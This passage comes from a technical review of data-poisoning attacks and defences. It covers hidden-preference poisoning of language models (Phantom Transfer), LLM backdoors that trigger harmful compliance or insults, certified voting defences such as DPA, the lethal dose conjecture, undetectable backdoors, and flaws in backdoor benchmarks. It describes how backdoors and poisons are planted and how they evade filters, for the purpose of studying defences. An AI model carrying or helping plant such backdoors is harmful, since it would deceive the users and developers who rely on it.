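A more important qualification is that every training example in the main tests was a poison, so removing a few per cent of the data left Phantom Transfer almost intact. In a separate experiment, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisons, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

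Souly and colleagues found that a larger clean dataset did not protect against their backdoors, but adding trusted data should weaken Phantom Transfer. A defender who measured only the number of poisoned examples, or only their share of the training data, would therefore misjudge one of the two attacks.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version of the attack with a trigger, using a half-poisoned dataset. It too survived paraphrasing and the informed judge. Directly questioning the finished model raised suspicion every time when the attack had no trigger, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

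This implies that filtering examples one by one cannot be enough, even with knowledge of the attack. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data comes from, examining datasets as a whole and auditing the model after training. They did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisons.

Paraphrasing weakens Phantom Transfer but doesn't reliably stop it, so some of the signal must survive a change of wording. Halloran and Bhatt's method might do better because it changes more of the text, but it works by steering harmful text towards harmless examples, and Phantom Transfer's poisons already look harmless. Nobody has reported testing the attack against this method or against a backdoor planted by the defender. To plant a useful backdoor, the defender would also have to guess that the attacker wanted to change the model's preferences, and which preference.

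### Which goals the tests cover

The table shows the average attack success without and with each defence. The MB-Defense figures are for its two larger models, and those for the dummy backdoor are for finished models, except in the mathematics test. "Guided rewriting" is Halloran and Bhatt's full method. "Untested" means that none of these research groups tested that defence against that goal. The groups used different models, poisoning rates and ways of judging answers, so small differences between columns mean little.

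| Attacker's goal | MB-Defense | Dummy backdoor | Guided rewriting | Paraphrasing | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: refuse ordinary requests | 75% → 2% | Untested | Untested | Untested | 84% → 0.1% | 84% → 5% |
| Backdoor: comply with harmful requests | Untested | 80% → 2% | 75% → 31% | 75% → 41% | 75% → 49% | 75% → 69% |
| Backdoor: insult the user | 80% → 0.2% | 98% → 1.5% | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
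| Backdoor: wrong answers in mathematics | Untested | Accuracy with trigger: 1% → 65% | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Any backdoor planted in pre-training | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| No trigger: comply with harmful requests | Untested | Untested | 69% → 31% | 69% → 62% | Untested | Untested |
| No trigger: hidden preference (Phantom Transfer) | Untested | Untested | Untested | 60% → 33% | Untested | Untested |
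| Targeted: a wrong answer to one chosen input | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Indiscriminate: lower ability in general | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

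## Splitting the data and voting, and the limits of proof

A certificate is a proof that holds for any poisoned examples up to a stated number, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average damage to simple models protected by outlier filters, while certificates based on voting apply to individual predictions and work with neural networks.

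### One poison, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually shortened to DPA. It has three steps:

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule. For images, add up the pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

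The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If it depended on the example's place in the dataset, an attacker could insert one poisoned example and move thousands of clean examples into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same examples always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

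An inserted poison lands in one part and affects one model. The other k − 1 models are exactly what they would have been without it. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. Removing a clean example can do no more damage than this. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against r insertions or removals whenever

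n₁ − r > n₂ + r

or equivalently r < (n₁ − n₂)/2.

Suppose 250 models classify a photograph of a dog, and 150 vote "dog", 90 vote "parrot" and 10 vote for other classes, so the gap is 60. After 29 poisons, the vote is at worst 121 to 119, and the answer is still "dog". A thirtieth poison could produce a tie at 120. DPA breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 30 if "dog" comes before "parrot" in the list of classes and 29 if it comes after.

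Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The same vote therefore tolerates only 14 or 15 altered examples.

The defender can get the certificate from models trained on suspect data, without a clean reference set. If those data contain at most 29 inserted poisons, removing them would make at most 29 changes, which the certificate covers, so models trained on the clean data would have voted for the same answer.

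### Which attacks the certificate covers

This calculation doesn't depend on what the poisons contain. They can be flipped labels, photographs with stickers or images from gradient matching, and several attackers can contribute them. An attacker who knows the assignment rule can choose which model each poison reaches, but the calculation already assumes the most damaging choice. DPA therefore covers attacks with any goal and any method of making poisons, including mixed and adaptive attacks, as long as they stay within its budget.

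In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the input, and the certificate guarantees only that the poisons did not change the answer to the stickered photograph. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the protection assumes the trigger would fail on models trained without poison. A sticker that hides the dog's face, for example, might cause an error even without poisoning.

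For indiscriminate attacks, the defender can count certificates over a whole test set. The certified fraction is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for a given number of poisons. With up to that many poisons, accuracy on the set cannot fall below this fraction.

The true minimum accuracy is somewhat higher than the certified fraction, which is calculated as if the attacker could pick a new set of poisons for every input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, measured the difference for a single poison on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, and found a certified fraction of 67.9% and a guaranteed accuracy of 68.8%.

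### What the guarantee costs

Each of the k models trains on only 1/k of the data, so with 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of insertions or removals at which the certified fraction is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
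| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum number of poisons the vote can tolerate, since k models can never tolerate more than k/2. But each model then trains on less data, which makes it less accurate, and weak models agree less often. On MNIST, using more parts still helps overall because handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples, but on CIFAR-10 the loss of agreement outweighs the higher maximum.

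The CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only nine poisons, or 0.018% of the training set, whereas most experiments with targeted attacks use 500. The 70% accuracy is also far below the 92% or more that an undefended network usually reaches. The problem is worse for language models, because certifying an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, would require at least 500 models, each trained on 1/500 of the text.

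A defender who can rule out some attacks can certify predictions against many more changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi designed a version of their defence for attackers who can flip labels but cannot alter images. Each model learns features from all the images but uses only the labels from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the median certificate rose to 392 flipped labels, with 89.0% accuracy. The certificate no longer covers triggers or altered images.

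### Overlapping parts and larger datasets

Finite aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed, improves the certificate by letting the parts overlap. With 250 parts and an overlap of 16, the defender cuts the data into 4,000 pieces and trains 4,000 models, each on 16 pieces. Each model still sees 1/250 of the data on average, and each poisoned example still reaches 1/250 of the models.

The improvement comes from knowing which 16 models share a given piece. If some of them already vote "parrot", a poison in that piece cannot win those votes again. One poison therefore narrows the gap by at most the equivalent of two votes in 250, and by less where the affected models disagree. The table shows certified fractions on CIFAR-10, with an overlap of 32 for 50 parts and 16 for 250 parts:

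| Poisons | DPA, 50 parts | Finite aggregation, 50 parts | DPA, 250 parts | Finite aggregation, 250 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

The last row is zero for 50 parts because neither method can then certify more than 25 poisons. Accuracy without poison barely changed. The gains are small relative to the extra computing, which rises in proportion to the overlap.

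In their study of practical aspects, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a much larger dataset of 1.28 million reduced-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model chose the right class 52.5% of the time. Voting lowered this to 35.9% with the data split into three parts and 18.3% with 16, and a 16-part split can certify a prediction against at most eight poisons. Accuracy fell less on an easier test, in which a model could name 100 classes and only one had to be right. A single model scored 97.0% on this test, and the 16-part vote scored 83.2%.

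Training took less time than people had assumed. A model that learns from less data can be smaller, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by the square root of the number of parts. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. But the 16 networks were slower to use, taking 119 seconds instead of 15 to classify 50,000 images in small batches.

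### Attacks larger than the certificate

Once the number of poisons exceeds the budget, the proof says nothing, but the vote may still help. Wang and Feizi tested this with black square triggers and changed labels:

| Trigger | Poisons | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70% | 23% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 85% | 57% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95% | 84% |
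| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98% | 97% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 81% | 2% |

Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each part about the same but divides the number of poisons. With 32 poisons and 16 parts, each model trains on about two. Wang and Feizi explain that a model can memorise so few examples without learning the trigger as a general rule, which they call poisoning overfitting. A model needs many examples to learn a single-pixel trigger but few to learn a conspicuous one, so the protection against conspicuous triggers soon disappears as the number of poisons grows.

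This protection depends on the attack, and Wang and Feizi suggest that attackers could design poisons that avoid the effect. The 16-model vote was also only 18% accurate on this task, too low for most uses.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that the small budgets reflect a limit on every defence rather than a weakness of voting. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisons, up to a constant factor. If a task needs 1,000 clean images and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50.

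Intuitively, if a dataset of N examples contains N/n poisons, a random sample of n examples contains one on average, so a learner that needs n clean examples can rarely count on getting them.

A more formal argument imagines two possible worlds. In one, the correct label for the photograph is "dog", and in the other it is "parrot". Let δ be the total variation distance between the data in the two worlds, which is roughly the share of examples that differ. The researchers prove two facts:

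- To tell the worlds apart with reasonable confidence, a learner needs at least about 1/δ clean examples.
- By changing δN examples on average, an attacker can make data from the first world look exactly like data from the second.

If n is about 1/δ for the hardest pair of worlds, the lethal dose δN is about N/n, as conjectured. But n could be larger than 1/δ, so the two facts do not prove the conjecture in general. The researchers proved it for three simplified tasks: matching ready-made clusters to labels, memorising unrelated labels, and separating classes whose examples form round clouds of equal size. Throughout, the attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can both insert and remove examples.

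If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence. With n examples in each part, DPA trains N/n models, and a clear majority can survive the loss of a fixed share of them. Better protection would then have to come from models that learn from less data. The researchers tested this by training DPA's models with stronger data augmentation. The new models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. This allowed the data to be split into more parts, so DPA could tolerate roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

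The conjecture concerns one input at a time, so it fits targeted attacks best. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks. An indiscriminate attacker has to harm many inputs with one set of poisons, but different inputs may need different poisons.

### Limiting time instead of number

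A limit on the number of poisons is of little use if an attacker can post as many web pages as they like. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes limiting when the attack happens instead, using two measures. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poison to the last.

The proof assumes that attackers cannot backdate poisoned examples, although they may delay genuine ones by blocking them and posting them again later. This assumption is reasonable for a developer who records when each item first appeared in their own collection, but riskier for one who relies on dates shown on other people's websites.

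Temporal aggregation assigns data to models by date instead of by DPA's assignment rule. Each month, the developer trains one new model on the last n months of data, and the latest k models vote. Suppose k is 25 and all the models would agree without an attack. An attack that began in the last 12 months can affect at most 12 models, so the other 13 outvote them even if the attacker posted millions of poisoned samples.

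The developer can also assume a limit on how long an attack lasts. Each month's data is used to train n models, so an attack that lasts τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 models. With n = 3, the same unanimous vote is safe against any attack that lasts up to ten months, whenever it took place.

Wang and Feizi built a benchmark from 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. A model must predict each headline's section after training on data from earlier months. Most of the 41 sections were active for only part of that period, which illustrates a drawback of the method. Older models vote on newer topics that they were not trained on. The certificate also does not protect against an attacker who started poisoning the data early enough and kept doing so.

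### Agreement between sources

A developer who buys data from several suppliers faces a different problem, because a dishonest supplier can poison everything it sends. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, designed a method for this case. One of the attacks they tested was subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs although the outputs never mention it. As with Phantom Transfer, a filter has nothing visible to find. The method has three steps:

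1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model, called a teacher, on each supplier's data.
2. Write a new response to every training prompt, choosing each token by a rule that favours what the teachers agree on.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

The simplest rule scores each possible next token v by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it,

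s(v) = min over i of π_i(v | c)

where c is the text so far and π_i is the probability from teacher i. The scores are then rescaled to add up to one. A second rule compares the teachers with the base model and keeps a change only if all of them moved in the same direction.

In the subliminal experiment, both datasets taught the student model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number sequences from a model with a hidden preference for pandas, and the other contained sequences from a model that preferred eagles. The student still added the joke 86% of the time, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. A single model trained on the pooled data kept more of the unwanted preference.

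The method also worked when three of four teachers had learned to give harmful medical advice, as long as all four had to agree. Under that rule, students trained with three different mixtures of good and bad teachers gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of responses. When Narang and colleagues required only three teachers to agree, and three were bad, 36 of 80 responses (45%) were bad. The looser rule is meant to preserve useful skills that one supplier's data may lack, so a developer choosing between the rules has to guess how many suppliers share a fault.

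The paper offers no certificate for its own method. Its only formal result concerns a rival method, which penalises a student for departing from its teachers. Narang and colleagues prove that this penalty averages the teachers, so part of one teacher's change gets through. For example, if one of two teachers makes a token 20% more likely and the other leaves it alone, the plain average makes it 10% more likely. Their own rule stops any single teacher from raising a token's score above another teacher's probability, but the scores are then rescaled and the student is retrained, so the rule does not bound what the student will do.

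The method also assumes that the developer knows where each example came from and that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker who poses as several suppliers could break the second assumption. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule. For text generation with a provable guarantee, they point to Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token. That guarantee holds only for a limited number of poisoned examples, so it does not suit cases where a supplier's whole dataset is bad.

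### Small groups that no algorithm can protect

Other proofs set limits on what defences can do. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that some learners cannot resist an attack on a small group of inputs, such as every dog of one breed. These learners are locally dependent, meaning their answers for a group depend only on the training examples from that group. An attacker who supplies enough mislabelled examples of that breed therefore controls the answers for it, however much clean data the developer has about other animals.

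The lethal dose conjecture leads to the same conclusion. When the task is to memorise unrelated labels, an input's lethal dose is about the number of times it appears in the training data. Rare inputs can therefore be attacked with few poisoned samples, and a larger dataset helps only if it contains more copies of them.

The proof uses a simplified model in which the data are a mixture of separate groups, but real learners may share information between groups. In the paper's experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and accuracy did not fall to zero for any group, even when poisons outnumbered its clean examples two to one. The proof also covers only automatic defences. A person checking a carefully labelled set of test photographs might notice that the model had started to fail on one breed, if the set included that breed.

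*Fragile Giants* (2024) extends the argument to learners that are only partly local. Its findings suggest that larger models depend more on local examples, which would make them more vulnerable to these attacks.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are impossible to find. Their two constructions both assume that standard cryptography is secure and that the attacker trains the model for somebody else.

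The first works for any model and uses a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key produce signatures that others can check but not forge. The backdoored model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. A defender who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot find an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

The second withstands inspection of the weights and training data by a defender, but it applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features. The attacker uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. DPA's certificates do not apply in either case, because they assume that the defender trains the model.

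In these attacks the attacker controls the training process, so they are not data poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned data alone cannot plant a backdoor with the same kind of protection if the secret enters training only through the labels. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. If an attacker can plant the backdoor with m labelled examples, ordinary training can learn V from m examples, so a defender with m similar examples can run the same training and recover V about as accurately. If V is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor.

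Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's model recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both did no better than chance. The attacker's model had partly memorised its training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

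The proof does not cover poisons that the attacker has optimised against the secret, or attackers who control the weights or the random numbers. It also assumes the defender has full access to the model and as many representative examples as the attacker used, correctly labelled as triggered or not.

Those examples may be hard to get. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together, and the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the model alone. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

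## How much of the range of attacks has been tested

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, but for most tasks that budget is small. Against larger attacks, experiments are the only evidence of what a defence covers. Two reviews, from 2022 and 2025, describe which attacks researchers had tested their defences against. Other work, mostly from 2026, examines how reliable those tests are.

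### The 2022 map of attacks and defences

Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences for image classifiers into a grid in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Each row is a kind of attack, defined by the attacker's goal, how the poisoned examples are made and whether the poisoned examples have labels that look correct. Each column is a type of defence, such as filtering the training data or reconstructing the trigger. Each cell lists the papers that tested that type of defence against that kind of attack.

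A cell with no papers contains a cross or a dash. A cross means the defence cannot apply, for example because the attack has no trigger to reconstruct. A dash means Cinà and colleagues found no test, so the defence might work or fail. A cell that lists papers is weak evidence, because it records only that someone ran a test, and not the dataset, the poisoning rate or the result.

Counting the different papers in each row gives these totals for 2022:

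| Attacker's goal | How the attacker makes the poisons | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Flipped labels | 10 |
| Indiscriminate | Optimised | 6 |
| Indiscriminate | Optimised, clean-label | 0 |
| Targeted | Optimised | 1 |
| Targeted | Feature collision, clean-label | 9 |
| Targeted | Optimised, clean-label | 5 |
| Backdoor | Patch trigger | 49 |
| Backdoor | Functional trigger | 20 |
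| Backdoor | Semantic trigger | 9 |
| Backdoor | Patch trigger hidden by feature collision, clean-label | 12 |
| Backdoor | Optimised functional trigger | 5 |
| Backdoor | Optimised patch trigger, clean-label | 1 |

Cinà and colleagues count eleven defences tested against semantic triggers, but this total includes two papers twice. Their total of one for optimised targeted attacks is easy to misread because it excludes clean-label attacks such as gradient matching, which five defences had been tested against.

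The zero is for attacks that aim to lower accuracy by making faint changes to much of the training set. It is now out of date, and may have been slightly wrong at the time, since other researchers had proposed adversarial training against such attacks in 2021. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) cites two further countermeasures, one that compresses the images and one from 2023 that alters them with adversarial augmentations. Attackers have responded with a method for protecting such poisons against data augmentation, cited in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a review of one attack of this kind.

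Cinà and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Their grid suggests a higher share, since it lists 22 defences in at least two of the rows for patch, functional and semantic triggers. By either count, most defences had been tested against at most one kind.

Adaptive attacks were rarer still. Cinà and colleagues list three that together broke six backdoor defences, and all three broke Neural Cleanse. The lack of a published attack on the other defences is weak evidence that they are secure, because researchers had mostly attacked the same few well-known methods.

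### What backdoor researchers test on

The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers only backdoors but goes into more detail. Of its 183 papers, 181 come from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. The other two describe defences that researchers often use for comparison.

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, they go further than in their introduction and write that the 73% were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The review does not clearly support this, since most defences were tested on three datasets.

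Most papers tested only one to five attacks, and the attacks were old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. Blended overlays a faint second picture on the image. SIG was introduced in a 2019 paper, which *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) cites. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, which would make it the newest of the five most common attacks. Most of the common attacks change the labels and use visible triggers.

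Researchers considered an adaptive attacker in about 58% of papers overall, and more often in papers at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that researchers almost never test against such attackers, which contradicts their own count. But researchers can consider an adaptive attacker without trying hard to defeat their own defence, so the 58% probably overstates how many defences were tested rigorously.

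Many of the papers also left out basic results. Only 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy, and about 5% of all the papers reported how long the defence took to run.

### Where attacks leave traces

Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy their test attacks were. This matters because defences check for traces in different places, such as the images, the network's features or its weights.

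Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces of ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets. They compared each image with and without the trigger, checked whether triggered images formed a separate group in the network's features, and looked for parts of the network that responded unusually strongly to the trigger. The table summarises how large the traces were for the attacks that depend mainly on poisoned data:

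| Attacks | In the image | In the features | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blended trigger (BadNets, Blended) | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Barely visible change (WaNet, BppAttack) | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to hide in the features (Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend) | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label (Narcissus, Grond) | High | Low to mixed | Low |

None of these groups was hard to detect in the image, the features and the weights all at once. Abad and colleagues had cited Grond as stealthy in all three, but Tajalli and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that clean-label attacks, which include Grond, change the image considerably. No single attack can therefore represent the rest when a defence is tested. A reasonable minimum would be to test one attack that is hard to detect in the image (such as WaNet), one in the features (such as Adap-Blend)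 and one in the weights (such as Grond).

### Testing existing defences under the same conditions

Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments with five attacks, three datasets and four types of network. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses one computed pattern as the trigger for every image. Only Narcissus is a clean-label attack. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and every defence used its default settings. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

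The paper gives the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others. Its table lists 16 defences in 15 rows because I-BAU and BAN share a row. The main comparisons show results for 13 of them. The other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, were tested separately on whether they could identify poisoned models. They detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed those from Narcissus.

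On MNIST, the type of trigger made little difference. Two defences, NAD and PDB, kept attack success between about 10% and 18% with clean accuracy of at least 92%. NAD retrains the suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, and PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training.

On CIFAR-100, results depended much more on the trigger. NAD and PDB cut attack success to 1% or less for triggers that add a local patch or a simple overlay, and kept accuracy at 60% to 70%. The Narcissus attack was harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift achieved the lowest attack success against it, but only by reducing accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered a better compromise, with 22% attack success and 53% accuracy.

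Compatibility clustering, a defence that groups training examples by whether learning from some helps the model with others, left BadNets with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. The rate without any defence was between 97% and 99%, so the method barely reduced the success of the attack that researchers use most often.

Most of the defences then failed on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average attack success followed by clean accuracy, with 1% of the data poisoned:

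| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 73.9%, 82.1% | 57.3%, 76.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 63.5%, 57.9% | 84.6%, 16.0% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4%, 63.2% | 84.7%, 19.6% |
| CBD | 46.0%, 59.9% | 27.8%, 32.7% |
| PDB | 36.7%, 64.8% | Did not finish |
| NAD | 33.2%, 64.5% | 50.0%, 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6%, 40.2% | 0.9%, 2.1% |
| Metasift | 22.7%, 12.3% | 0.2%, 70.8% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1%, 55.2% | 2.9%, 14.6% |

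On ImageNet-1K, the networks had clean accuracy of roughly 64% to 82% without a defence. Only Metasift stopped the attacks and left the model usable. BadExpert preserved accuracy but did not stop the attacks, and most of the other defences seriously damaged the model. PDB, one of the best methods on the smaller datasets, did not finish within ten hours.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much the attack success rate against each defence varied between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB appeared the most consistent. But the first two made the model nearly useless on ImageNet-1K, and PDB had no result on that dataset. A defence can therefore look consistent because it ruins the model, which this measure doesn't detect.

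The ImageNet-1K results include only three effective attacks, all of which change labels. The two clean-label attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, succeeded less than 0.1% and less than 2% of the time, respectively, even without a defence. A clean-label attacker can usually poison at most one class, which is only about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. Even Metasift's success is therefore not evidence that it stops clean-label attacks on large datasets.

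Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably made several defences look worse than they would with tuning. But none of the five attacks was designed to defeat a particular defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better than these results suggest.

### How test conditions change an attack

Any defence looks good against a weak attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested attacks instead of defences and found that many depended on favourable conditions. They first recreated the original experiments for four clean-label attacks, running 100 trials of each. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, Convex Polytope 88%, a clean-label patch backdoor 86% and the hidden trigger backdoor 69%.

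They then changed one condition at a time:

- With a more common training algorithm and random cropping and flipping of the images, feature collision fell to 51% and Convex Polytope to 19%.
- When the victim used ResNet-18, a widely used network, the hidden trigger backdoor fell to 18%.
- When the attacker did not know the victim's type of network, feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden trigger backdoor all fell below 20%.
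- When the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for, feature collision fell to 7%.

The original experiments were also small, with 10 to 50 trials on CIFAR-10. Some used a fixed pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes, and success rates changed dramatically when pairs were chosen at random. Some supposedly clean-label poisons were obviously altered, including an unrecognisable photograph of a cat.

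Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with the same limits for every attack. No colour value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255, and the researchers chose the targets at random. These are the success rates without any special defence:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only, known network | CIFAR-10, last layer only, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
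|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Untested | Untested | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label patch backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

No attack was strongest in every test. Gradient matching did best on CIFAR-10 when the victim model was trained from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope did better on Tiny ImageNet. Gradient matching also succeeded far less often than the roughly 90% in its original tests, probably because the benchmark allowed only fainter changes to the images and averaged the CIFAR-10 results over three types of network.

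These differences can make a defence look better or worse than it is. If a defence includes random cropping and flipping and the undefended model does not, part of the defence's apparent benefit comes from these standard training steps. Many defences, however, were tested against Bullseye Polytope with an attacker who knew the pretrained network exactly. An attacker without that knowledge succeeded only a tenth as often on CIFAR-10, so those tests were harder than many real attacks would be.

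Newer attacks are just as sensitive to the share of data poisoned. Adap-Patch is a backdoor attack designed to be hard to detect in the network's features. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 with it, it succeeded 92% of the time, but when they poisoned 5%, it succeeded only 30% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the pattern was reversed, and the attack succeeded 3% of the time with 0.3% poisoned and 67% of the time with 5% poisoned. A researcher who tested a defence only in the settings where the attack is weak could report low attack success even if the defence did nothing.

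A defence's performance also depends on the set-up. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used clean CIFAR-10 images to fine-tune models poisoned with the BadNets attack. They did this in two set-ups, with nominally the same attack, dataset and defence. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 1.5% in the set-up of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor defences, and 37% in their own set-up, which used a similar network and a lower poisoning rate.

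### Tuning and selection

Researchers who develop defences on the same few attacks are likely, even in good faith, to keep the ideas and settings that happen to work against those attacks. This makes results on those attacks a poor guide to results on others. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had chosen most defences' settings by experiment, with no clear method for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation.

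An extreme case is tuning a defence on the attack used for the final test. BackdoorBench includes a defence called ANP, which disables suspicious neurons whose scores pass a threshold. Xu and colleagues found that the benchmark's threshold was set by checking attack success on the test images, which a real defender can't do without knowing the trigger. When they replaced this method with a rule that never used attack success, the accuracy a clean model lost under ANP rose from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

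They also found that a setting in BackdoorBench had distorted the reported effect of some defences on accuracy. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which improves the model's final accuracy. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, including WaNet, the first reduction in step size was scheduled for the end of the run, so it never took effect. The poisoned models therefore started with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning then raised it, so the defences appeared not to reduce accuracy.

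To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues changed only that setting. They used models with almost no poison and no working backdoor, and averaged the results of three defences based on fine-tuning. The defences raised accuracy by 1.8 points under WaNet's original schedule but lowered it by 0.8 points under the ordinary one. Giving BadNets WaNet's faulty schedule turned a loss of 0.5 points into a gain of 2.1.

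The error makes comparisons between attacks unreliable, because a defence can seem to have no drawback against WaNet for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The error does not affect attack success rates or the ranking of defences against any one attack. In two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, the claim that the defence had no drawback was based mainly on the distorted results.

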